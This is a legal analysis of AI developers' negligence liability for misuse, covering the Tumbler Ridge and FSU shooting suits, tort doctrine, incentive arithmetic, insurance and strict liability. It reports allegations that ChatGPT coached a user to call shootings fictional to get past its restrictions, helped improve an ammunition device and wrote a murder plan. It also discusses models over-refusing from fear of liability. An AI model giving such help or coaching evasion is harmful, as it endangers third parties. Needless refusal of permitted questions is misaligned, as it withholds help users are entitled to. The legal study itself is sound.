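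OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a claim over the Florida State University shooting. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow replied in October 2026 that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The court does not appear to have decided the motion yet.

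If OpenAI's statement that it "could not have known" means that no employee knew what this man intended, it is a good answer to the claim that OpenAI should have warned somebody. It is a weaker answer to the claim that ChatGPT should not have given him certain help, because a developer can build safeguards against requests that suggest an attack without knowing who will make them. Under Florida's broad test for duty, the judge might accept that mass violence was a foreseeable risk and leave the jury to decide whether the safeguards were reasonable.

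The gunman's requests may also have looked harmless. A question about when a building is busiest could come from a student who wants a quiet place to work. The more ordinary the questions, the harder it is to argue that a careful developer would have refused them, or that the answers made any difference. A court would have to consider the whole conversation and what reasonable monitoring would have detected in it.

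Another suit, from November 2026, alleges more active help. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a claim that ChatGPT encouraged a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" for murdering him. If the claimant proves this, OpenAI would struggle to compare ChatGPT to a mushroom encyclopedia, whose publisher gives every reader the same information and knows nothing about any of them.

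### Tumbler Ridge: a warning inside the company

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. She shot two family members at home and six people at the local secondary school. Another 27 people were injured, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

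Some facts are undisputed. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police, and she opened another. Altman later apologised to the town for OpenAI's failure to alert the police.

The claimants say that OpenAI knew much more. They allege that its automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning" about eight months before the shooting. An internal safety team then recommended telling the police, but company leaders vetoed this, according to the complaints described in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). OpenAI denies that its head of global affairs took part in the decision, and has said that the messages did not meet its threshold for contacting the police.

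The government of British Columbia sued in September, making the same allegation about the rejected recommendation. It argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP", the Canadian police, could have prevented the tragedy (complaint quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested any of these allegations.

OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where most of the witnesses and records are. It said the shooting raised questions about local policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The individual claimants replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's rules could leave some families with very little compensation for a death.

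In November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 Tumbler Ridge shooting suits on different grounds. It argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games, and that neither the company nor Altman had a duty to warn the police (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

The First Amendment argument concerns what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar. It does little to answer the complaint that OpenAI's staff should have called the police, since that complaint does not seek to punish the company for anything it said or published. Against that complaint, OpenAI has to rely mainly on the argument that it owed no duty.

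Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, bases the duty on a California rule about psychotherapists. In *Tarasoff v Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient had told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later did so. The state's Supreme Court held that a therapist with reason to think a patient is dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Stacey argues that ChatGPT played a role similar to a therapist's for some users, including Van Rootselaar.

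OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That is true, but a court can still extend a common-law duty to a similar relationship. Stacey may have more trouble showing that there was an identifiable victim. California has since limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a "reasonably identifiable" victim, so he would need evidence that Van Rootselaar's messages pointed to particular people or perhaps to her old school. A court might also hesitate to treat every chatbot that a lonely person confides in as a therapist.

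The latest ruling concerns evidence, not liability. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep most of the chat logs secret. She found that OpenAI had not shown that a federal law protecting stored communications applied to ChatGPT. She also described ChatGPT's responses to someone who presented herself as a minor with mental-health problems as a central issue, so the cases concern those responses as well as OpenAI's failure to alert police.

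### Has any court ruled on jailbreaks or fine-tuning?

Tumbler Ridge is hard to put in a single category. Van Rootselaar got round a safeguard by replacing her banned account, but that was not a jailbreak. *Mother Jones*, as summarised by CP24, also reported that ChatGPT advised her to describe mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical to avoid its restrictions. The Raines allege something similar. If Van Rootselaar followed the advice, the case would also involve a jailbreak.

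| Situation | Main cases | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A user harmed himself | *Garcia*, *Raine* | The judge let most of *Garcia* proceed before it settled; *Raine* has no known ruling on liability |
| A user harmed others without needing a trick | Florida State, and parts of Tumbler Ridge | No known ruling on liability |
| A user got round a safeguard | *Raine*, and parts of Tumbler Ridge | No known ruling on the misuse defence |
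| A third party fine-tuned the model | None of these cases | These cases do not raise the question |

All of these suits concern hosted services, and none depends on a third party having altered the model's weights, so they offer little guidance on fine-tuning. A court may have decided a fine-tuning case without publishing an opinion, as American trial courts often do. A lawyer trying to predict how a court would rule on fine-tuning would learn more from the old cases on meat grinders and moulding machines than from *Garcia* or *Raine*.

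### How would Tumbler Ridge come out under the Donoghue line?

Even if an English judge assumed that all the Tumbler Ridge allegations were true, the families could not win merely by showing that OpenAI should have expected some of its many users to be violent. *Smith v Littlewoods* rules out liability based on foreseeability alone, and a company that knows only of a general risk of violence does not know whom to stop.

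Their better argument is that OpenAI had a warning about one person. Warnings about one police officer helped the claimant in *Hartwell*, and Lord Brandon thought similar knowledge could have changed the result in *Littlewoods*. An account that was flagged for attack planning and then read by human reviewers who found it alarming is a much clearer warning than the police had in *Hartwell*. It also points to physical injury, as the majority in *Rankin's Garage* required.

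Specific knowledge does not create a duty by itself. The police in *Michael* knew who had threatened the victim but owed her no duty, and it would be odd if a software company had to do more than the police to protect a stranger.

English law has also been less willing than California's to make therapists protect strangers. In *Palmer v Tees Health Authority* (1999), a psychiatric outpatient abducted and murdered a four-year-old girl. Her mother alleged that he had told hospital staff a child would be murdered after his discharge. The Court of Appeal struck out the claim because the hospital could not have identified the girl as a likely victim. Stacey's comparison between ChatGPT and a therapist would therefore be of little help to him in England.

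The families would do better to separate what OpenAI failed to do from what it supplied.

| Allegation against OpenAI | How an English court might see it | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| It did not call the police | A failure to protect people from someone else's crime | Poor, without a promise or special relationship |
| It let a banned user open a second account | A failure to prevent access, but also a renewed supply of the service | Uncertain, and dependent on whether OpenAI could have recognised her |
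| ChatGPT gave her practical help with the attack | OpenAI's own conduct, which made the danger worse | Best on duty, but difficult on causation |

The allegation that ChatGPT gave practical help fits the rule in *Tindall* that people must take care not to make matters worse. *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on improving an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer. If OpenAI knew enough to ban her in June, and later helped her with her weapons when it should have recognised her, it did more than fail to act. The claim would be weaker if she had used a new name and nothing obvious linked her to the old account. OpenAI has since promised to detect repeat offenders better and to refer more threats to the police, according to The News International.

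Those promises suggest that better precautions were possible, but they don't prove that OpenAI was careless before it made them. In 1869 the English judge Baron Bramwell warned against assuming that because the world gets wiser as it gets older, it was foolish before. American federal courts generally exclude evidence of later improvements when it is offered to prove negligence, though they may admit it if the defendant denies that a precaution was feasible.

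If a duty existed, the burden of making one telephone call would look trivial compared with eight lives. OpenAI would ask the court to consider its whole policy instead. A low threshold for calling the police could send armed officers to the homes of novelists, frightened teenagers and people with intrusive thoughts, and might stop some of them from seeking help. That is a serious reason for having a threshold, but it is less persuasive in this case if trained reviewers had already read the messages and judged the threat credible.

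Causation may be harder for the families to prove than breach. British Columbia says that a call "could" have prevented the shooting, but a claimant in England must usually prove that it probably would have. The judge would need to know what the police could lawfully have done in June 2025, and whether that would still have protected anyone the following February. If the families rely on ChatGPT's practical help, they would have to show that it contributed to the deaths and injuries, which could be difficult if Van Rootselaar already had working guns and never used the device.

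A Canadian court might be more willing to find a duty of care. *Stewart v Pettie* (1995) confirmed that a bar owes a duty to other road users who may be hurt by a customer it over-served. In *Childs v Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada refused to extend that duty to people who host private parties, partly because a bar profits from the drinking and is better able to monitor it. Like a bar, OpenAI sells a service and monitors how people use it, and it had allegedly noticed that this customer was dangerous.

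The comparison is imperfect because drunk drivers seldom mean to hurt anyone and Canadian law closely regulates alcohol sales. But it gives the families a better starting point than *Michael* does, and it could become relevant if OpenAI succeeds in moving the cases to British Columbia. What ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar would then matter a great deal. On 8 December, Judge Corley ordered the release of most of the logs but held back the conversations about weapons and explosives, which are the most likely to show whether ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar practical help.

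## Does the test give developers reason to make models safer?

The prospect of paying damages may persuade a developer to fix a jailbreak or test a model properly before anyone gets hurt. Economists have long defended negligence liability on that ground. Their argument assumes that courts set the right standard of care and that people harmed by carelessness usually win their claims, and neither is certain when AI models are misused.

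### The economic case for negligence

A developer that cares only about money compares the cost of a precaution with the damages it would expect to pay without it. If courts apply the Hand formula, a developer is careless when it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. If every careless developer also pays full damages, omitting such a precaution costs the developer more than taking it.

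For example, a developer can spend £20m a year on safeguards that cut the yearly chance of a £2bn harm from 3% to 1%. The expected harm falls from £60m to £20m a year, so the safeguards save £40m and are worth their cost. If the developer buys them, it spends £20m and owes nothing for any harm that still occurs, because it was not careless. If it goes without them and courts always hold it liable, it expects to pay £60m a year in damages, so it buys the safeguards.

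The careless developer pays £60m, even though a third of that harm would have happened anyway, because a claimant only has to show that the safeguards would probably have prevented her injury. They would have prevented two injuries in three, so on those figures every claimant succeeds.

The same rule can also remove the incentive completely. A cheaper precaution that cut the chance from 3% to 2% would save £20m a year, but it would prevent only one injury in three. Without better evidence, no claimant could prove that the precaution would have prevented her injury, so the developer would expect to pay nothing for leaving it out.

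The incentive also fails if too many good claims fail or the developer can't afford to pay.

| Position of the careless developer | What it expects to pay each year | Does it spend £20m on safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Always liable, and able to pay | 3% × £2bn = £60m | Yes |
| Liable only 30% of the time | 30% × £60m = £18m | No |
| Always liable, but with assets of £500m | At most 3% × £500m = £15m | No |
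| Liable 30% of the time, with assets of £500m | At most 30% × £15m = £4.5m | No |

With these numbers, the developer does better by being careless unless more than a third of claims succeed. Even a 30% success rate looks optimistic for misuse claims in England, given the rules on intervening acts and on duties to protect strangers.

Many victims will never sue. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that if a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. They add that most viable claims settle before a final judgment, which can take years or even decades.

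A lawsuit can also damage a company's reputation, and Ramakrishnan cites studies which found that this deters companies more than the money they lose in court. In the second row of the table, the safeguards would be worth buying if a lawsuit also cost the developer £3m a year in lost customers. Negligence claims are well suited to damaging a company's reputation, because the claimant's lawyers have to find out what the company knew and decided. Ramakrishnan also cites research on American car recalls, which found that private lawsuits had helped to start some of them.

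Market forces already encourage companies to avoid accidents that hurt their own customers, but do much less to protect everyone else (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). A business choosing a chatbot has good reason to avoid one that gives its staff bad advice, but less reason to care whether a criminal can jailbreak the model to harm strangers.

### Harms larger than the company

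Ramakrishnan gives an example of a developer worth $5bn whose model could cause $200bn of harm. The developer can choose between three safety programmes. The last two columns below follow from Ramakrishnan's figures.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of the harm | Expected harm | Most the developer would expect to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4bn | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2bn | $50m |
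| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1bn | $25m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $200m | $5m |

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law gives even this developer a significant reason to choose the advanced or comprehensive programme, because a careful company may escape liability altogether. A company's lawyers can then tell managers that good safety practices offer some protection against ruin.

The argument works for the advanced programme if a court would accept that programme as reasonable care. The developer would then spend $50m and owe nothing, whereas the basic programme would cost it $60m in safety work and expected damages. But it doesn't work for the comprehensive programme, which costs twice as much as the developer would expect to lose by doing nothing.

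A court that weighed costs against benefits would require the comprehensive programme, since the extra $150m prevents $800m of expected harm. If the developer foresaw this, the advanced programme would no longer protect it from liability, and its cheapest choice would be the basic one. In this example, the developer would therefore take less care than if the court required only the advanced programme. Ramakrishnan does say that the strength of the incentive depends on how closely courts' decisions follow the reduction in risk.

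Trout considered which developers could survive a $20bn liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, but smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived if investors had put in more money. Those estimates used figures from 2025, and Anthropic has since grown enough to file for a stock market listing. Insolvency is therefore mainly a problem with small developers and the worst disasters.

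A company facing ruin may also become more reckless. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has already caused enormous harm and is awaiting judgment. It has little left to lose, so it may "gamble for resurrection" by rushing out a riskier model that could earn enough to save it.

### Does liability discourage developers from looking for risks?

A developer that tests its model for misuse creates evidence that the misuse was foreseeable. Ramakrishnan argues that this gives companies a reason not to investigate risks or disclose the ones they find. A company can use its tests to show that it took care, but the same records may help a claimant prove causation and show that the company knew of the danger. In the United States, such knowledge can also lead a jury to award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. English courts award these only in narrow circumstances, so the problem is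 probably smaller in England.

Manufacturers of chemicals and other dangerous products have faced the same temptation. Ramakrishnan thinks it is more worrying in AI because so much of the expertise and information is inside the companies. If they don't study how a model might help someone make a biological weapon, few others may be able to.

Ignorance is a poor defence because a court asks what a reasonable developer ought to have known. A company that avoids an obvious safety test can be careless for that reason alone.

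Developers seem to see safety testing as useful in court. OpenAI's formal answer in *Raine* relies on "thorough testing" before release and on the safety scores the company published. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch before Google. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by saying its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict. Each developer said it had taken reasonable precautions.

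Kierans and colleagues argue that good records reduce a responsible developer's liability. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of how a nuclear operator manages risk could reduce its liability. But nuclear operators also have inspectors who can demand those records, and even that doesn't always work. Kierans and colleagues say that Japan's system before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of awkward facts while companies formally followed the rules.

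The reply works only if claimants can win often enough against a developer that did no testing. Suppose the developer in the £2bn example suspects that its model has a weakness, but would need a £1m test to confirm it. Testing and then fixing the weakness would cost £21m. If claims against a developer that never tested succeed 10% of the time, it expects to pay £6m and has no financial reason to test. If they succeed half the time, it expects to pay £30m and should run the test. Testing becomes worthwhile at a success rate of 35%.

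The reply is most likely to fail for new kinds of risk. If every serious developer tests whether its models will write malware, a claimant can easily criticise a developer that doesn't. But if only one company has thought of a test and decides not to run it, nobody outside the company may realise that the test was possible, so the standard of what developers ought to know depends heavily on what they have chosen to find out.

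A claim can also fail on causation. Ramakrishnan discusses an objection by Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours stricter liability for AI developers, that the claimant must prove proper testing would have led the developer to do something that prevented her injury. This is difficult if nobody knows what testing would have found. Ramakrishnan answers that American courts often relax the rules on proof when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a court may infer that the act caused it. English courts relax the rules less readily, so a developer in England has more to gain from not testing.

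Withholding information about harm can also prevent lawsuits. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) studied 45 leading makers of medical devices. American regulators normally publish reports of injuries and faults, but between 1999 and 2019 they let manufacturers of certain devices file summaries in a database that the public could not see, which eventually held 5.8 million reports. Lawsuits became more likely as the number of public reports rose, but not as the number of hidden reports rose.

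The manufacturers had told the regulator about those problems, so they were not avoiding knowledge. People in the industry also told Galasso and Luo that hiding serious incidents was not a common motive. The result still suggests that a company that keeps its findings private will face fewer claims than one that publishes them, so liability may not make AI developers more open.

Legislation can require developers to disclose some information regardless of how that affects their liability. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes a California law that requires large AI companies to report the risks of their technology and the safeguards they use. The law caps financial penalties at $1m, which is small compared with the damages a candid report might lead to.

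### Care beyond the standard

Once a developer has done enough to avoid being careless, further care doesn't reduce the damages it has to pay. In the £2bn example, a 1% chance of harm remains after the developer has bought its safeguards. Suppose its engineers believe that spending another £5m a year would halve that chance, preventing £10m of expected harm. A fully informed court would require the extra spending. But if no competitor does the same and the only evidence is the engineers' own judgement, a court would probably not find the developer careless for refusing, so the developer can save the £5m.

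Uncertainty about the standard may reduce this problem, because a developer unsure how much care is enough has reason to take a little more than it thinks necessary. Courts also compare a company with its competitors, which gives developers that lag on safety a reason to catch up but gives the leading ones much less reason to improve.

The test does the least to encourage research into new safeguards. The company that does the research pays the whole cost, while its competitors can copy the result. Trout lists this among the reasons why AI companies do too little safety research. A post from the Institute for Law & AI is otherwise very optimistic about liability, but accepts that liability can't solve this problem by itself. Liability makes a company consider the harm it does to others, but doesn't reward it for helping them. A company that invents a safeguard may even take on a new obligation,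 since a court could then expect it to use the safeguard in all its models.

### Should the model be on the market at all?

The careful developer in the £2bn example still imposes £20m of expected harm on other people each year and pays for none of it. If the model earns £5m in profit and benefits nobody else, releasing it does £15m more harm than good, but the developer would release it anyway.

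According to Ramakrishnan, Weil sees this as a basic weakness of negligence, which he thinks lets courts ask whether a developer took adequate precautions but not whether it should have released the model at all. The usual comparison is with a careful driver who takes a longer route because it is prettier. No court would call the driver negligent for that choice, although the extra miles put more pedestrians at risk.

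Ramakrishnan disagrees and cites *Lance v Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. The driver escapes liability because people generally accept the ordinary risks of driving, but they have not accepted the release of AI models that might do serious harm in ways nobody can predict.

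Ramakrishnan is right that courts can find a release negligent. But a judge would have to be confident that the model did more harm than good overall, which is much harder to decide than whether two weeks was too long to leave a reported jailbreak open. English judges would rarely reach that conclusion because of misuse, so developers face little financial pressure not to release a model.

That may not be a bad thing if the model does a lot of good that its developer isn't paid for. Suppose its users gain £30m a year more than they pay. Releasing the model is then worthwhile despite the £20m of expected harm, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm might not release it. Ramakrishnan puts great weight on such benefits, for example when a model helps a doctor diagnose a rare disease.

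Van der Merwe and colleagues describe another way the incentive can go wrong. Each company judges for itself how risky its model is, so the companies most eager to release may be those that have most badly underestimated the danger. The threat of damages has little effect on managers who are sure nothing will go wrong.

### Harms that nobody can claim for

Some harms have no identifiable victim or cause. For example, a jailbroken model might spread many false stories during an election campaign without causing any voter an injury that a court would compensate. Or it might cost 100,000 people £50 each. The total loss would be £5m, but each person's loss would be too small to sue over.

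In England, the rule on purely economic loss creates a much larger gap. It bars most fraud victims' claims, so developers have almost no financial reason to prevent fraud, one of the most obvious kinds of misuse. A developer that planned its safeguards only around English damages would concentrate on poisons and weapons and largely ignore fraud.

The difficulty of tracing harm might also encourage developers to release open weights. Ramakrishnan points out that the developer of a hosted model can keep logs that may show a criminal used it. After an attack with an open-weight model, the victims may be unable to prove which model the attacker used. If claims succeeded in 30% of cases involving a hosted model but only 5% of those involving an open-weight one, a developer could cause four times as much harm with open weights and still pay less in damages.

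Negligence offers some protection against this, because a court may decide that releasing the weights was itself careless. Ramakrishnan thinks this risk gives developers a reason to hesitate. That risk deters little if victims don't know whom to sue. But a company that sells access to its model would usually lose far more revenue by giving the weights away than it would save in damages, so the legal advantage is more likely to matter to a company that already had commercial reasons to publish them. Other developers may be tempted to keep fewer logs of their hosted models instead.

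### What happened in other industries?

Medical devices provide some of the best evidence on how liability changes what companies do. In 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy after widespread problems with its product. Patients then sued DuPont, a large chemical company that had supplied one of the materials. Other suppliers became afraid to sell to makers of any kind of implant.

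Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, used these events as a natural experiment. They compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, which had also led to many lawsuits. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could buy materials elsewhere. This suggests that the decline was caused by the supply of materials rather than a general loss of interest in implants.

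DuPont's own polymer research did not suffer, because implants were only a small part of its business. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four or five years later.

Galasso and Luo suggest that something similar could happen in AI. A company that supplies a general-purpose technology may stop serving the riskiest customers if it can't predict the harm and many of those customers are too small to pay for it. The developer of a foundation model might refuse to let hospitals or security researchers adapt it because the income would not justify the risk. This would reduce the developer's liability, but patients might be worse off. The fall in patents doesn't show whether patients were worse off in the earlier case, since Galasso and Luo did not weigh the lost devices against the injuries they might have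 caused.

Their later study of 45 manufacturers found effects that were narrower and partly beneficial. Using data from 1995 to 2020, they compared how often companies applied to sell new devices before, during and after major lawsuits. Applications from the companies being sued fell by about 40% in the product category concerned. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, and applications recovered soon after the lawsuits ended. Competitors' applications in the same category fell by about half as much, but the effect did not spread to other kinds of device.

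New devices also seemed to become safer. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems reported with devices that companies introduced during and after a lawsuit, and the companies' patents suggested that they were doing more work on safety. Galasso and Luo didn't know how many people used each device, so they could not calculate how often it hurt someone. Their evidence supports, but does not prove, the idea that liability makes products safer.

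The slowdown may partly reflect legal advice. A company that redesigns its product during a lawsuit risks giving the claimant evidence that the old design was defective, and people in the industry confirmed that this worried them. Galasso and Luo note that American states differ on whether courts admit a redesign as evidence, and that claimants' lawyers can use it in other ways. A seven-year delay would be far too long for a hosted model that people jailbreak every day.

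Two earlier studies found that liability can encourage innovation. American companies that spent more on liability insurance in the 1980s also did more research, and states that reduced doctors' liability later had fewer medical device patents. Together with the implant study, this suggests that liability works better when it falls on a company that can make the product safer. DuPont could do little about the design of a jaw implant except stop supplying the material.

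By the same reasoning, liability for a jailbreak of a hosted model should do more good than liability for what a stranger does to downloaded weights. But all of this evidence comes from products that went wrong. Companies may have less incentive to prevent deliberate misuse, because they can blame the criminal.

There is much less evidence about AI developers. OpenAI promised better detection of banned users after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and Ramakrishnan reports that several developers now monitor conversations for signs of mental distress. Lawsuits may have contributed to these changes, but so may bad publicity, pressure from governments and the companies' own wish to prevent deaths.

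Liability could also make models less useful without making them much safer. The easiest way for a developer to avoid claims over drug overdoses may be to have its model refuse all questions about doses, including those from worried parents. In its published principles for its Claude models, Anthropic warns against advice that is too cautious because of "fear of liability". The company evidently sees this as a real danger, but the warning doesn't show that its models avoid it.

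### Do insurers make developers more careful?

Insurance seems likely to make a developer less careful, since somebody else will pay for its mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, argues that insurance can still reduce harm if the insurer does enough to prevent losses. The insurer can make the developer pay the first part of any claim, charge more to companies with poor safeguards, or refuse to cover those without basic ones.

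In the £2bn example, an insurer that expected every claim to succeed would have to charge the careless developer at least £60m a year more than the careful one. The careless developer would then pay more every year, even if no disaster occurred. But if claims succeeded only 30% of the time, the difference would fall to £18m, and the developer would again do better without the safeguards. Insurance can therefore pass on the incentive that liability creates, but it can't replace liability. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on proposals for AI policy in California, makes the same criticism of relying on insurance alone.

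A company with £500m in assets also has little reason to buy £2bn of insurance cover. Without insurance, a £500m disaster would already wipe out its assets, so the extra £1.5bn of cover would mainly protect the victims.

Experience with computer security gives some reason for optimism. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that insurers in the 2010s grew nervous about cyberattacks they could not assess. As a result, precautions such as multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password, became standard. But Trout also lists failures, in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged companies to tick boxes and hide information.

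An insurer can easily check whether a company uses multi-factor authentication, but will find it much harder to judge whether a model will resist jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet. The result of a jailbreak test may also be out of date within weeks.

Insurers may not want the business anyway. Trout found in late 2025 that existing policies probably covered most small AI accidents, but not catastrophes. The policies typically excluded warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and capped the payout on any one claim.

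Jergler (2026) reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that by July 2026 insurers were preparing to exclude more AI risks. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) wants the American government to help build a stronger market for AI insurance. Some start-ups already offer specialised cover, but Trout doubts that insurers will do much to prevent catastrophes unless the law requires developers to insure against them.

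Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), the company also disclosed that it had agreed to cover some losses without limit and that its insurance had not fully covered a $1.5bn copyright settlement.

These gaps in insurance may give a company as large as Anthropic more reason to take care, because it has to pay more of any damages itself. When the developer is small, they mostly hurt the victims, who lose the chance of being paid by an insurer. In both cases, insurers have less financial reason to check the developer's safeguards.

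### Which safety work does the test encourage?

Negligence encourages some kinds of safety work much more than others. The table assumes that the misuse could cause physical injury.

| Safety work | Why a developer might do it | What weakens the incentive | Likely pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching a reported jailbreak of a hosted model | The report has a date, and delay is easy to prove | Attackers may soon find another jailbreak | Strong |
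| Monitoring a hosted model | Ignoring a clear alert looks careless | Logs also help claimants | Moderate |
| Red-teaming, or paying people to attack the model | Leaving out a usual test looks careless | The results show what the developer knew | Moderate for familiar risks, weak for new ones |
| Training that resists tampering | Releasing dangerous weights without it may be careless | The method may not work, and a stranger causes the harm | Weak |
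| Publishing safety findings | Openness may help to show care | Competitors benefit, and claimants gain evidence | Weak, and sometimes negative |

The test could encourage or discourage monitoring. A developer that keeps good logs and acts on them can show a court how careful it was. One that can't afford to review its alerts might face less legal risk with a system that raises fewer of them. Courts could discourage this by asking what reasonable monitoring would have found.

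Whether negligence law encourages tamper-resistant training depends largely on whether the method already works. A claimant can criticise a developer for not filtering its training data, but not for failing to invent a way to make refusals survive hostile fine-tuning. Negligence law therefore gives developers very little reason to do the research most likely to make open-weight models safer.

When a developer publishes a description of a new jailbreak that also works on other companies' models, those companies can no longer say that they had no way of knowing about it. They come under more pressure to fix their models, which may benefit the public a good deal. But the developer has paid for the research, admitted a weakness in its own model and perhaps shown criminals how to exploit it, and it gets nothing in return under the law of negligence for making its competitors' models safer.

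## Would a different liability rule do better?

Negligence law gives the developer of a hosted model good reason to fix a reported jailbreak. It gives developers much less reason to invent better safeguards, and when someone misuses downloaded weights, it rarely makes anyone else pay for the harm. Legislators could make developers pay without proof of carelessness, treat models as products, protect developers that pass an inspection, or write the required precautions into a statute.

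Two cases show how much each change would matter. In the hosted case, a man poisons a colleague using instructions he got through a jailbreak that the developer had known about for two weeks. In the open-weight case, someone downloads a model, removes its refusals and uses it to poison a neighbour. Under negligence, the colleague has a reasonable argument against the developer, but the neighbour has a poor one.

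### Strict liability

American law usually makes people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger pay for the resulting injuries, however careful they were. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* proposes much the same rule for frontier AI development. Under such a rule, the colleague would have to prove that the model contributed to her poisoning, but not that the developer was negligent.

Strict liability would restore an incentive that is lost under negligence. In the earlier example, a precaution cut the yearly chance of a £2bn harm from 3% to 2%. Under negligence, the developer expected to pay nothing for leaving it out, because no claimant could show that it would probably have saved her. Under strict liability, the developer pays whenever the harm occurs, so the precaution saves it £20m a year in expected damages. The developer will therefore take the precaution if it costs less than that.

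Strict liability also rewards precautions that no court would think to require. Weil points out in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that a regulator has to settle how dangerous AI is before it can write sensible rules, and experts disagree deeply about that. Under strict liability, nobody has to settle it in advance, because each company makes its own estimate and pays if harm follows.

Choi points out that strict liability works by making the better-informed party use its information. If developers don't know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost, the rule only penalizes them. That describes open-weight models fairly well, since nobody can yet make their refusals permanent. Even so, a penalty would give developers a financial reason to look for a method, while negligence gives them almost none.

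A strict liability rule would also have to settle whether a criminal's deliberate misuse excuses the developer. English law already imposes strict liability for some dangerous things that escape from land, but a stranger's deliberate act is usually a defence. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), somebody blocked a washbasin on an upper floor and left the tap running, and the water ruined a tenant's stock below. The Privy Council held that the building's occupier did not have to pay. If Parliament abolished the need to prove carelessness but kept that defence, the developers would escape liability in both poisoning cases.

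Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, deliberately excludes misuse. It would make a developer liable if its model did something that would be a civil wrong had a human done it, but only if neither the user nor anyone who had fine-tuned the model intended the wrong or could reasonably have foreseen it. In Weil's example of a case the bill would cover, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business and the agent, unprompted, steals people's identities. The bill would help neither the colleague nor the neighbour, because both poisoners intended harm.

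### Benefits that developers don't capture

Ramakrishnan rejects strict liability for misuse. One of his examples is a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and empty it. Another is a model that makes sending email much more efficient, including for someone who distributes malware. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay in both cases merely because the model was useful. Ramakrishnan thinks virtually every court would refuse to impose liability in such cases.

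He makes a similar argument about fine-tuning. Suppose a university obtains a model's weights and carelessly trains the model to diagnose rare diseases, and a wrong diagnosis harms a patient. The university may well be liable, but strict liability would make the original developer liable too, even if the developer had no reason to doubt the university's competence. American courts have often refused to make the supplier of a sound component pay for someone else's defective product, partly because the supplier could not insure against everything its customers might do. A general-purpose model has many more possible uses than a valve or a screw.

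A developer collects only part of the value its model creates, but strict liability would make it pay for all the harm caused by misuse. It might therefore withhold things that would do more good than harm.

Suppose a model's answers about toxic chemicals are worth £8m a year to farmers, pharmacists and students, but add only £1m to the developer's profit. They also lead to £3m of expected harm through misuse, so society gains £5m a year overall. Under strict liability the developer loses £2m a year by providing the answers, so it makes the model refuse. Under negligence it can keep providing them if a court would agree that the benefits justify the risk.

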